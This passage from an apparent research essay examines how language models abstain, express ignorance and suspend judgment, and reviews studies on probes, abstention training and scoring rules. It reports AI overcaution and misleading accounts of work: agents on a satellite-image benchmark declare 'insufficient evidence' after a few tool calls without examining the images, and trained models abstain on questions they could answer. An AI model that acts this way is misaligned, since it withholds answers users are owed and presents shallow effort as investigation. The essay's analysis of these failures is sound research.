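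The size of the effect is harder to judge. The paper measures the predictions with Brier scores, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where 0 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest. But a model that is right 90% of the time would score 0.09 by always predicting 90%, and these models were right more than 80% of the time on the easiest problems.

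Luo and colleagues also used the probe to decide when the model should ask the teacher a question. This turned right answers into wrong ones as often as it corrected wrong ones. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 90.6% to 93.1% on school maths but fell from 36.7% to 30.0% on 30 olympiad problems, where the margin of error is about 17 points. In most of the experiments, the teacher was the same model with the same information, so the model had little to learn by asking. The result is therefore better evidence about self-correction than about inquiry, which usually means consulting a source with new information.

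### Giving up before looking

Agents, which are models that can use tools, can consult outside sources. In *EarthRecord* (2026), they use satellite images to answer questions about how land has changed over four decades, and they can always reply that there is insufficient evidence. That is the right reply to 12 of the questions. Ten models gave it in at least 30 of 36 attempts at those questions, while Gemini 3 Flash gave it in five.

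An agent that gave up immediately on every question would get all 36 right, so these scores don't by themselves show good judgment. Some agents come close to doing this on other questions. On questions that require recognising something, three OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, replied "insufficient evidence" in 30% to 43% of attempts, typically after two or three tool calls and mostly without opening an image. When they did answer, they typically made five to ten tool calls.

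Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered 15 of the 28 recognition questions that GPT-6.1 Terra declined in all three of its attempts, so the evidence needed to answer was often there. On the questions that also needed a map, two of the models compare as follows.

| Model | Declined | Right when it answered | Right out of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | about 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | about 72% |

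Astra's answers were more reliable, but it gave far fewer of them. Giving fewer answers would make sense if a wrong one were very harmful. Even then, a person who wanted to know the answer would look at the pictures before deciding that they don't show it.

Guilielmo would not count these early refusals as suspended judgment, because the agent hadn't finished examining the matter. They don't fit Friedman's account either, since the agent could have kept pursuing the question but stopped. The reply reads as if the agent had investigated, and only the record of tool use shows that it hardly did.

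A stricter test would ask the same question three times, with the decisive image near the top of the search results, far down the list, or missing. An agent trying to answer the question should stop soon after it finds the image, search longer when the image is further down, and decline to answer only after checking the likely places. An agent that declines merely because the question looks difficult would do so after about the same number of steps each time.

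### Expressions of ignorance as a matter of style

Even a sincere-sounding "I don't know" may have little to do with what a model has learned. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on Classical Chinese, the written language of China's older literature, and gave it no post-training. They then measured its perplexity, which is higher for text the model gives a lower probability, on 276 historical statements. Perplexity averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented events and 133 for real events with an invented detail, with 92 statements of each kind. In one statement of the third kind, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, which is true, and then presents the art of flying, which is invented.

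The model's probabilities therefore distinguished real history from fiction, but its expressions of uncertainty did not. Phrases such as "does not know" and "has not heard" appeared in 8.3% of its replies to familiar kinds of question and only 3.5% of its replies to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in the training text, where officials often begin an answer with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer confidently and in detail. The model had learned to use this polite formula in the same contexts as the old texts.

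The researchers acknowledge that the difference between the two rates is only suggestive, because it comes from seven snapshots of one model's training run. It is clearer that the gap in perplexity between real and invented events grew during training, while the rate of uncertain phrases on unfamiliar questions showed no upward trend. In seven other small models, trained on English or Japanese, expressions of uncertainty didn't match the models' knowledge either.

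Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn to admit ignorance only through explicit training. Their evidence supports this for models with up to 1.6 billion parameters.

Post-training can fix this, but it can also teach a new convention. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, developers built a set of factual questions and replaced answers with "IDK" when they depended on a particular source, such as the calories in a product, or on an unstated date, such as current statistics. These labels depend on the kind of question and not on what the model has learned. A model could reproduce them perfectly by recognising those kinds of question, just as the Classical Chinese model recognised places where a humble phrase belonged.

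### "It is closed, but I don't believe that"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. A model that understood this would grasp how words depend on a speaker's state of mind, which it would need to use "I don't know" properly.

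In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", spoken by someone called Robin. Overall, the models ranked these sentences as less sensible than "The side gate is closed, but that's okay" and more sensible than "The side gate is closed, but it isn't", as people do.

The models' judgments also depended on what Robin was doing. In one version, a teacher has asked her to read the first half of the sentence from a worksheet and add her own comment, so she isn't asserting that half herself. With reasoning turned on, the models accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often in this version. Acceptance of the ordinary sentence rose by only six points, so the larger rise was not just a general effect of the classroom setting.

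Zheng and colleagues then checked whether these judgments came from thinking about Robin's state of mind. They described 12 situations that differ in what is true, what evidence Robin has and what she believes. The models rated how likely she was to say each of four sentences in each situation. Separately, they rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said.

The two sets of ratings often conflicted. Suppose Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models rated her as likely to say the walkway isn't safe and unlikely to use Moore's form of words. But when given Moore's form of words, they treated her situation as a likely explanation for them.

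The models' written reasoning points to a different method. In 70% of the chains of reasoning produced without context, the models stated a rule, for example that sincere assertion implies belief, and rejected the sentence on that basis. Nearly half of all the chains mentioned Moore's paradox by name. The models never reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could properly say. The researchers point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Together with the conflicting ratings, however, this reasoning suggests that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences.

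The same ratings show when the models expect Robin to say "I don't know". The table gives this reply's share of the total rating in three of the situations, with reasoning turned on.

| Model | No evidence | Evidence on both sides | Believes it, but pretends to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 89% | 82% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97% | 94% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 98% | 95% | 70% |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 79% | 69% | 49% |
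| K2-Horizon 7B | 84% | 70% | 40% |
| K2-Horizon 36B | 93% | 92% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82% | 68% | 57% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90% | 84% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84% | 76% | 46% |

Every model in the table gave "I don't know" a slightly higher share when Robin had no evidence than when the gate looked closed from one side and open from the other. The difference almost disappeared when the models instead rated how likely each situation was, given that Robin had said "I don't know". The two ratings were within three percentage points of each other.

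These two cases are very different when it comes to suspended judgment. If Robin has no evidence, Robin may never have thought about the gate, which would be mere non-belief. If Robin has evidence on both sides, Robin is like the juror who finds the evidence evenly balanced. The models are right that the same words fit both cases, and that someone teasing a friend might use them too. So even if a model used "I don't know" exactly as people do, we could not tell from those words alone which state it was in, or whether it was in any.

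The ratings are also easier to get right than they look. The descriptions of the first two situations both state that Robin has no view, so a model only has to match "no view" with "I don't know". And because the ratings are about Robin, a model could get them right and still fail to answer "I don't know" when it should.

A model's next action can distinguish cases that its words can't. Experimenters could put an agent in Robin's place and let it check the gate. If the agent had no evidence, any look at the gate would help. If one camera showed the gate closed and another showed it open, the agent should find out which camera is faulty or look from a third angle. Looking through the same two cameras again would suggest that it isn't responding to the conflict. If it then relied on neither answer until it had resolved the conflict, it would behave as Friedman's account predicts, but that behaviour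 would also fit a model that represents only probabilities and how new evidence would change them.

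## What this means for training models to abstain

Developers can teach a model to abstain by showing it examples of abstention or by rewarding it for abstaining when it would otherwise be wrong. Both methods reduce false answers, whether or not the model can suspend judgment. They also tend to make it withhold answers it could have given, and they usually treat an open question the same as a question about an obscure fact.

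### Labels and special tokens

The most direct way to train a model to abstain is to use its own failures as examples. In R-Tuning, developers check how consistently a model answers each training question, replace the uncertain answers with "I don't know", and train the model on the result. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, tested R-Tuning with Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. Compared with prompting the model to answer or abstain, R-Tuning cut wrong answers from 55.3% to 18.4%. Right answers also fell, from 38.7% to 24.8%, because the model abstained on 56.8% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, also trained with R-Tuning, abstained on 87.4%.

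The effect was worse on questions unlike those in the training data. With prompting alone, Llama correctly answered 81.7% of a set of multiple-choice science questions. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 87.8% of them and got only 10.3% right, so it was abstaining on many questions it had previously answered correctly. Part of the problem is that developers fix the labels before training, but the model keeps changing as it trains. The labels also don't show why "I don't know" was the right reply, so a model can associate the phrase with almost any feature of the questions.

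Another method adds a token to the vocabulary that is used only to abstain. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model can choose this token at any point in its reasoning and receive a fixed reward. The reply then ends, and a fallback takes over, such as a refusal or a handover to someone else. If a right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and the token 0.3, the model would do best to stop once its chance of reaching the right answer fell below 30%.

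Training a model to abstain with a special token avoids some of the problems of abstaining in words. "I don't know" can be a polite formula, as it was for the model trained on Classical Chinese, and there are many other ways to express ignorance. The token has a single probability that researchers can read directly. But it doesn't show why a model abstained, so the model would use the same token for the historian's birth year, the invented novel and P versus NP.

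### Scoring answers and silence

Kalai and colleagues propose scoring models as some human exams score students, by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −3. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

by answering. This is 0 when p is 0.75, so answering pays only above 75% confidence. At 0.5 it scores −1.0 on average, and at 0.8 it scores +0.2. In general, a penalty of L puts the threshold at L/(1 + L). The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.

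In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the corrected figure and recommend stating the scoring rule in each question. They note that the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, only ranked a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above 0 for a wrong answer fits that ranking, so the ranking doesn't determine how confident a model should be before it answers.

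GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were given 4,326 obscure factual questions and told how much credit they would get for abstaining. All four abstained more when the credit was higher. But when the credit was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 for a wrong answer, all four scored below zero, so a model that always abstained would have scored higher.

Whether a developer adopts an improvement may also depend on the scoring rule. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under plain accuracy scoring, this lowered Gemini's score from 0.71 to 0.61, because some of the withheld answers were right. When the question stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1, the same procedure raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

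Stating a penalty for wrong answers doesn't always have much effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models school maths problems and difficult medical and scientific questions, with stated penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right scores an average of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 per question.

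### Training with penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues therefore used the penalty in the training reward. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult maths problems with different penalties for wrong answers. With no penalty, the model was wrong 11.4% of the time and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell to 6.25%, while right answers fell by about one percentage point to 87.6%. With a penalty of 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.39% of the problems and right answers fell to about 63%.

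The version trained with a penalty of 10 therefore lost about three right answers for each wrong answer it avoided. That is still worthwhile if errors are ten times as bad as right answers are good. With errors weighted that way, the version trained with no penalty scores about −0.25 per problem, while the one trained with a penalty of 10 scores about +0.35. Whether a model abstains too much depends on how bad its errors are, as well as on how many right answers it withholds.

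The same is true of Llama's results on Natural Questions. The last two columns of this table apply penalties of 1 and 3 to the figures that Gao and colleagues report.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.17 | −1.27 |
| "I don't know" labels | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | +0.06 | −0.30 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | +0.13 | −0.75 |
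| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +0.26 | −0.07 |

KARL, the method Gao and colleagues propose, does best when the penalty for an error is 1. When the penalty is 3, it does slightly worse than training with the simpler rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and no method in the table does better than abstaining on everything.

### Why training can end in silence

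Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on all of them. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps, but on only 10% by step 300. The recovery suggests the model could still solve the easy puzzles while it was abstaining on them.

Gao and colleagues argue that one cause of excessive abstaining is how training compares replies. A common method samples a group of replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose five of eight replies are wrong and score −1, while three abstain and score 0. The average is −0.625, so training reinforces abstaining. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and all of these groups push the model toward abstaining. If it then abstains in every reply, all the scores are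 equal and the model learns nothing more.

KARL gives abstaining a reward of +1 if no reply in the group is right, and −1 if at least one is. This discourages the model from abstaining on questions it can answer, but it also encourages guesses that are unlikely to be right. If a model is right 30% of the time, eight independent attempts will include at least one right answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94). The reward then favours answering, although the 1, 0 and −3 rule would favour abstaining.

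*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause. Training often includes an anchor, a penalty for moving far from the original model, which is meant to stop the model from drifting towards never answering. If the model answers with probability a, the gradients from the reward and the anchor both contain the factor a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5, but only about 0.01 at a = 0.01. The anchor therefore weakens as the model stops answering, which is when it is most needed.

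Their analysis assumes that answering every question would lose points on average, and that the model uses a shared signal to decide whether to answer different questions. Under these conditions, pressure to abstain on hard questions also affects easy ones. Within ten training steps, the language models in their experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve. The average reward rises towards zero as the wrong answers disappear, so a developer who watches only that figure will think training is going well.

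### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues recommend training a model to answer every question and report its confidence, then applying a threshold only when people use the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model in this way. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model reports, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

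If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports probability q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model maximizes this by choosing the answer with the highest p and reporting q = p. At p = 0.5, for example, reporting 0.5 gives an average reward of 0.25, while reporting 0.9 gives only 0.09.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model on questions that came with both, one or neither of the two passages needed to answer them. They measured the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right. The gap was 0.37 when training rewarded only right answers and 0.03 with their method, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On other kinds of questions, their method reduced the gap from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

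A confidence report lets developers change the threshold without retraining, but it doesn't always give the best results. Mohamadi and colleagues found that, on maths problems, models trained directly with a penalty scored higher than a thresholded confidence model whenever errors were penalised. The stability that Che and colleagues want may therefore come with some loss of performance.

### What looking up the answer is worth

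An accurate confidence figure doesn't show why a model is uncertain. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.5 on two yes-or-no questions, one about an obscure fact and one about an open problem. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, answering either question scores −1 on average. Abstaining is better in both cases and earns the same reward, so training with this scoring rule does not teach the model to distinguish the two questions.

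Adjusting the reward for abstaining to a question's difficulty doesn't solve this, because neither of the two rewards described here depends on why the model's attempts failed. *TIAR* points out that rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer always put the threshold for answering at a 50% chance of being right. Its alternative gives abstaining a reward of 1 when every attempt fails and 0 when half succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that can search, sets a base reward for abstaining that rises as an earlier version of the model becomes less likely to be right.

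An open problem also has no answer key, so nobody can score a definite answer until someone settles the problem. A developer could mark "nobody knows" as correct, but that label can go out of date. If a model gives "no" a 95% probability for P versus NP, the expected score for answering is 4 × 0.95 − 3 = +0.8. Under the rule, the model should answer with a flat "no", though "probably not, but nobody has proved it" is a better reply. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every useful response.

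Now suppose the model can look things up, but each look-up subtracts 0.1 from its score. If looking up the obscure fact raises its confidence in the best answer from 0.5 to 0.95, answering scores 0.8 on average, or 0.7 after the deduction. Looking up the open problem leaves its confidence at 0.5, so the model should still abstain, and it loses 0.1. The best choice is now to look up the obscure fact and to abstain on the open problem without a look-up.

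In decision theory, the value of information is the expected score of the best action after a look-up minus the expected score of the best action without one. This is 0.8 − 0 for the obscure fact and 0 − 0 for the open problem. A look-up is worthwhile if its value is greater than the penalty for making it, even if it might fail. If the model finds a record of the obscure fact with probability r and abstains otherwise, the look-up has a value of 0.8r. With a penalty of 0.1, it is worthwhile whenever r is above 12.5%.

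Someone who thinks models don't need suspended judgment can reply that all these figures come from probabilities. The model needs its current probabilities, an estimate of how a look-up would change them, and the scores. This reply correctly describes what the model should do. A single confidence figure would not be enough, but the richer state in the third hypothesis would be, because it includes how evidence would change the model's credences.

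A separate attitude might still be useful. A model that had marked a question as open could react to a relevant report later without re-estimating the value of every possible search. Such marks would resemble the research agenda Jane Friedman describes. But a stored list of questions and probabilities could do the same job, so a mark's usefulness would not show that it was an attitude.

### Matching the response to the source of uncertainty

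The look-up example assumes that the model can tell which kind of question it has. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 650 cases. The model should search if it lacks a necessary document, ask the user if the question is ambiguous, and reason step by step if it can't work out the answer from what it has.

Qwen2.5-72B, the best of six models, chose the right response in 55% of cases, and GPT-4o in 49%. Always asking the user would have been right in 38%, and Llama-3-70B came close to doing that. It recognised 97% of the ambiguous questions, but also treated most of the others as ambiguous and identified only 2% of the cases that exceeded its own ability. In one example, a user wants a yoga class in New York and the model has a document about classes in London. The model may ask whether the user means London instead of searching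 for a better document.

Liu, Peng and colleagues improved these choices by having the model write a follow-up question before deciding what to do. For the request "Locate the best yoga class in my city", the follow-up might be "Which city are you referring to?" The researchers then supply a possible answer, such as New York, and ask the model for a different one. If the model can easily offer another, such as London, the follow-up has several possible answers and the model should ask the user. If it can only repeat the supplied answer, the follow-up probably concerns a fact and the model should search. If the follow-up only rephrases the original request, the model should reason further. With this method, GPT-4o chose correctly in 61% of cases.

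In one study, researchers trained a smaller Qwen model to write better follow-up questions. The model put its questions to a search system or a simulated user, and training favoured those that led to a right answer. When GPT-4o used the trained model's questions to choose a response, its accuracy was 61%, compared with 54% using the untrained model's questions and 61% using GPT-4o's own. This training rewards a model for obtaining useful information, which is closer to inquiry than rewarding it for saying "I don't know".

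All three situations have a remedy, however, so the test never requires a model to conclude that a matter is unsettled. The researchers would reserve "I do not know" for questions such as what the weather will be in 2050. A model would probably treat P versus NP as a factual question and search for an answer. Searching is reasonable as long as the model can recognise a report that the problem is open and stop there.

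Taparia and colleagues divide uncertainty differently, by measuring how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when they reword the question, retrain the model with different random settings, or sample several answers to the same wording. Variation across wordings calls for a clarifying question, variation across retrained versions calls for a search or more data, and variation across samples calls for a change in how the model chooses its tokens.

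On the trivia questions tested, the measure meant to tell a model when to search predicted errors no better than chance, scoring about 0.50 for both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B. One possible reason is that versions retrained from the same model share its false answers, so they agree even when they are wrong. The measure for ambiguity predicted errors better, scoring 0.71 and 0.76, but that doesn't show that it detects ambiguity. It could miss the ambiguity in the question about *Casino Royale*, for example, if all five rewordings got the answer 2006.

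Neither scheme has a category for open questions. Developers who want one would need to train on cases where the right response is to say what is unsettled, give the likelier answer if there is one, and stop looking. They would also need closely matched cases where one more search finds the answer, or the model could learn to give up on difficult questions.

### Neutrality as a rule

Some neutral replies are not due to missing knowledge. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should show professional reticence on divisive moral and political topics, as a judge or civil servant would. It may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. The constitution does not require neutrality where the evidence is clear, such as on the shape of the Earth.

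A rule to abstain governs what a model expresses, so a model can follow it without being neutral. Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a balanced reply and 0 for taking a side on whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. A model with a credence of 0.95 that it does and one with a credence of 0.5 earn the same reward for the same balanced reply. The reward therefore doesn't move the first model's credence towards 0.5 or make it treat the question as open.

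The rule might produce suspended acceptance in Flamini's sense, in which someone deliberately relies on neither answer. But this also requires more than balanced wording. Experimenters could test this by asking the model to write a business plan that depends on the effect of the minimum wage. If the model writes that economists disagree but assumes large job losses throughout the plan, it has still relied on one answer.

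Developers should also check whether a model stays neutral because the evidence is unsettled or because the topic is controversial. They could compare its answers to politically charged questions that the evidence settles, equally charged questions that it doesn't settle, and unsettled questions that nobody argues about. A model that is neutral on every charged question, including the settled ones, has learned to respond to controversy rather than evidence. That may make it less offensive to some users, but it would also be less accurate.

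### Training under the three hypotheses

If a model has only candidate answers with probabilities, developers should make its confidence accurate and set the threshold themselves. The model can't decide when to search from confidence alone, so developers could add a rule that it tries one quick search before abstaining. With the figures above, the rule gains 0.70 on each obscure fact and loses 0.10 on each open problem, so it gives a net gain if more than one in eight of these questions is an obscure fact. The model would have to learn which problems are open from its training text or from the search.

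If a model also represents how evidence would change its probabilities, developers can use this by rewarding the whole sequence of actions and penalizing each look-up. The training questions should include some that a search answers, some that have an answer the search doesn't find, and some that no search could answer. If every search succeeded, training would not teach the model when to stop searching.

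If a model represents some questions as open, training should teach it to use that representation to choose a suitable reply and to inquire further. Training it to give the same "I don't know" to questions about invented novels, forgotten birthdays and unsolved problems would encourage it to treat them alike. Developers could instead use pairs of prompts like those proposed for the Riemann hypothesis, with and without a credible report that someone has settled the question. Rewarding the model for a particular probe reading would be risky, because it might learn to produce that reading without changing how it uses the information.

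Developers can start before they know which of the three hypotheses is true. Accurate confidence and sensible searching are useful under all of them. Training on pairs in which a question's status changes wouldn't harm a model that has only probabilities, because it would learn to use the report.

### Checking that training changed more than wording

Developers can check whether a trained model abstains too much by asking it the same questions without letting it abstain. If it gets most of the questions it had abstained on wrong, it abstained because of a real limit, but if it gets most of them right, it may have learned to abstain even when it can answer correctly. Whether it should have answered also depends on the penalty for errors. Under the rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer, abstaining is still better on questions where forced answers are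 right 60% of the time, because answering would score −0.6 on average. At 85%, answering would score +0.4, so the model is abstaining too much. Developers should group the questions by confidence before calculating these percentages, because an overall average can hide easy questions among the hard ones.

Tests of abstention should also vary in form. A model trained to write "I don't know" could be asked to choose a numbered option, leave a form field blank or pass the question to a colleague. If it abstains only when it can use the trained phrase, training has mainly changed its wording. The tests should cover new subjects too, since Llama abstained on nearly all science questions but did not show the same pattern on Natural Questions.

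Another check is to supply the missing information. A model that abstained on the historian's birth year should give the year after reading the parish register and use it in later calculations, such as the historian's age when a book came out. If it calculates the age correctly but still replies "I don't know" when asked for the birth year, that reply no longer reflects the information the model is using.

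Hidden states can help show what training changed in the model. Researchers could record them for the same questions before and after training, retrain their probes for each version, and compare the probes' accuracy and the effects of steering. If probes detect whether a question is open equally well in both versions, but altering that information changes the reply only after training, then training would have connected existing information to abstention. Post-training seems to have connected name recognition to declining in much the same way.

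The use test can then show whether that connection extends beyond the reply. If altering the information changes whether the model says "I don't know" but leaves its plans and searches the same, the training has changed how the model reports its uncertainty but not what it does about it.
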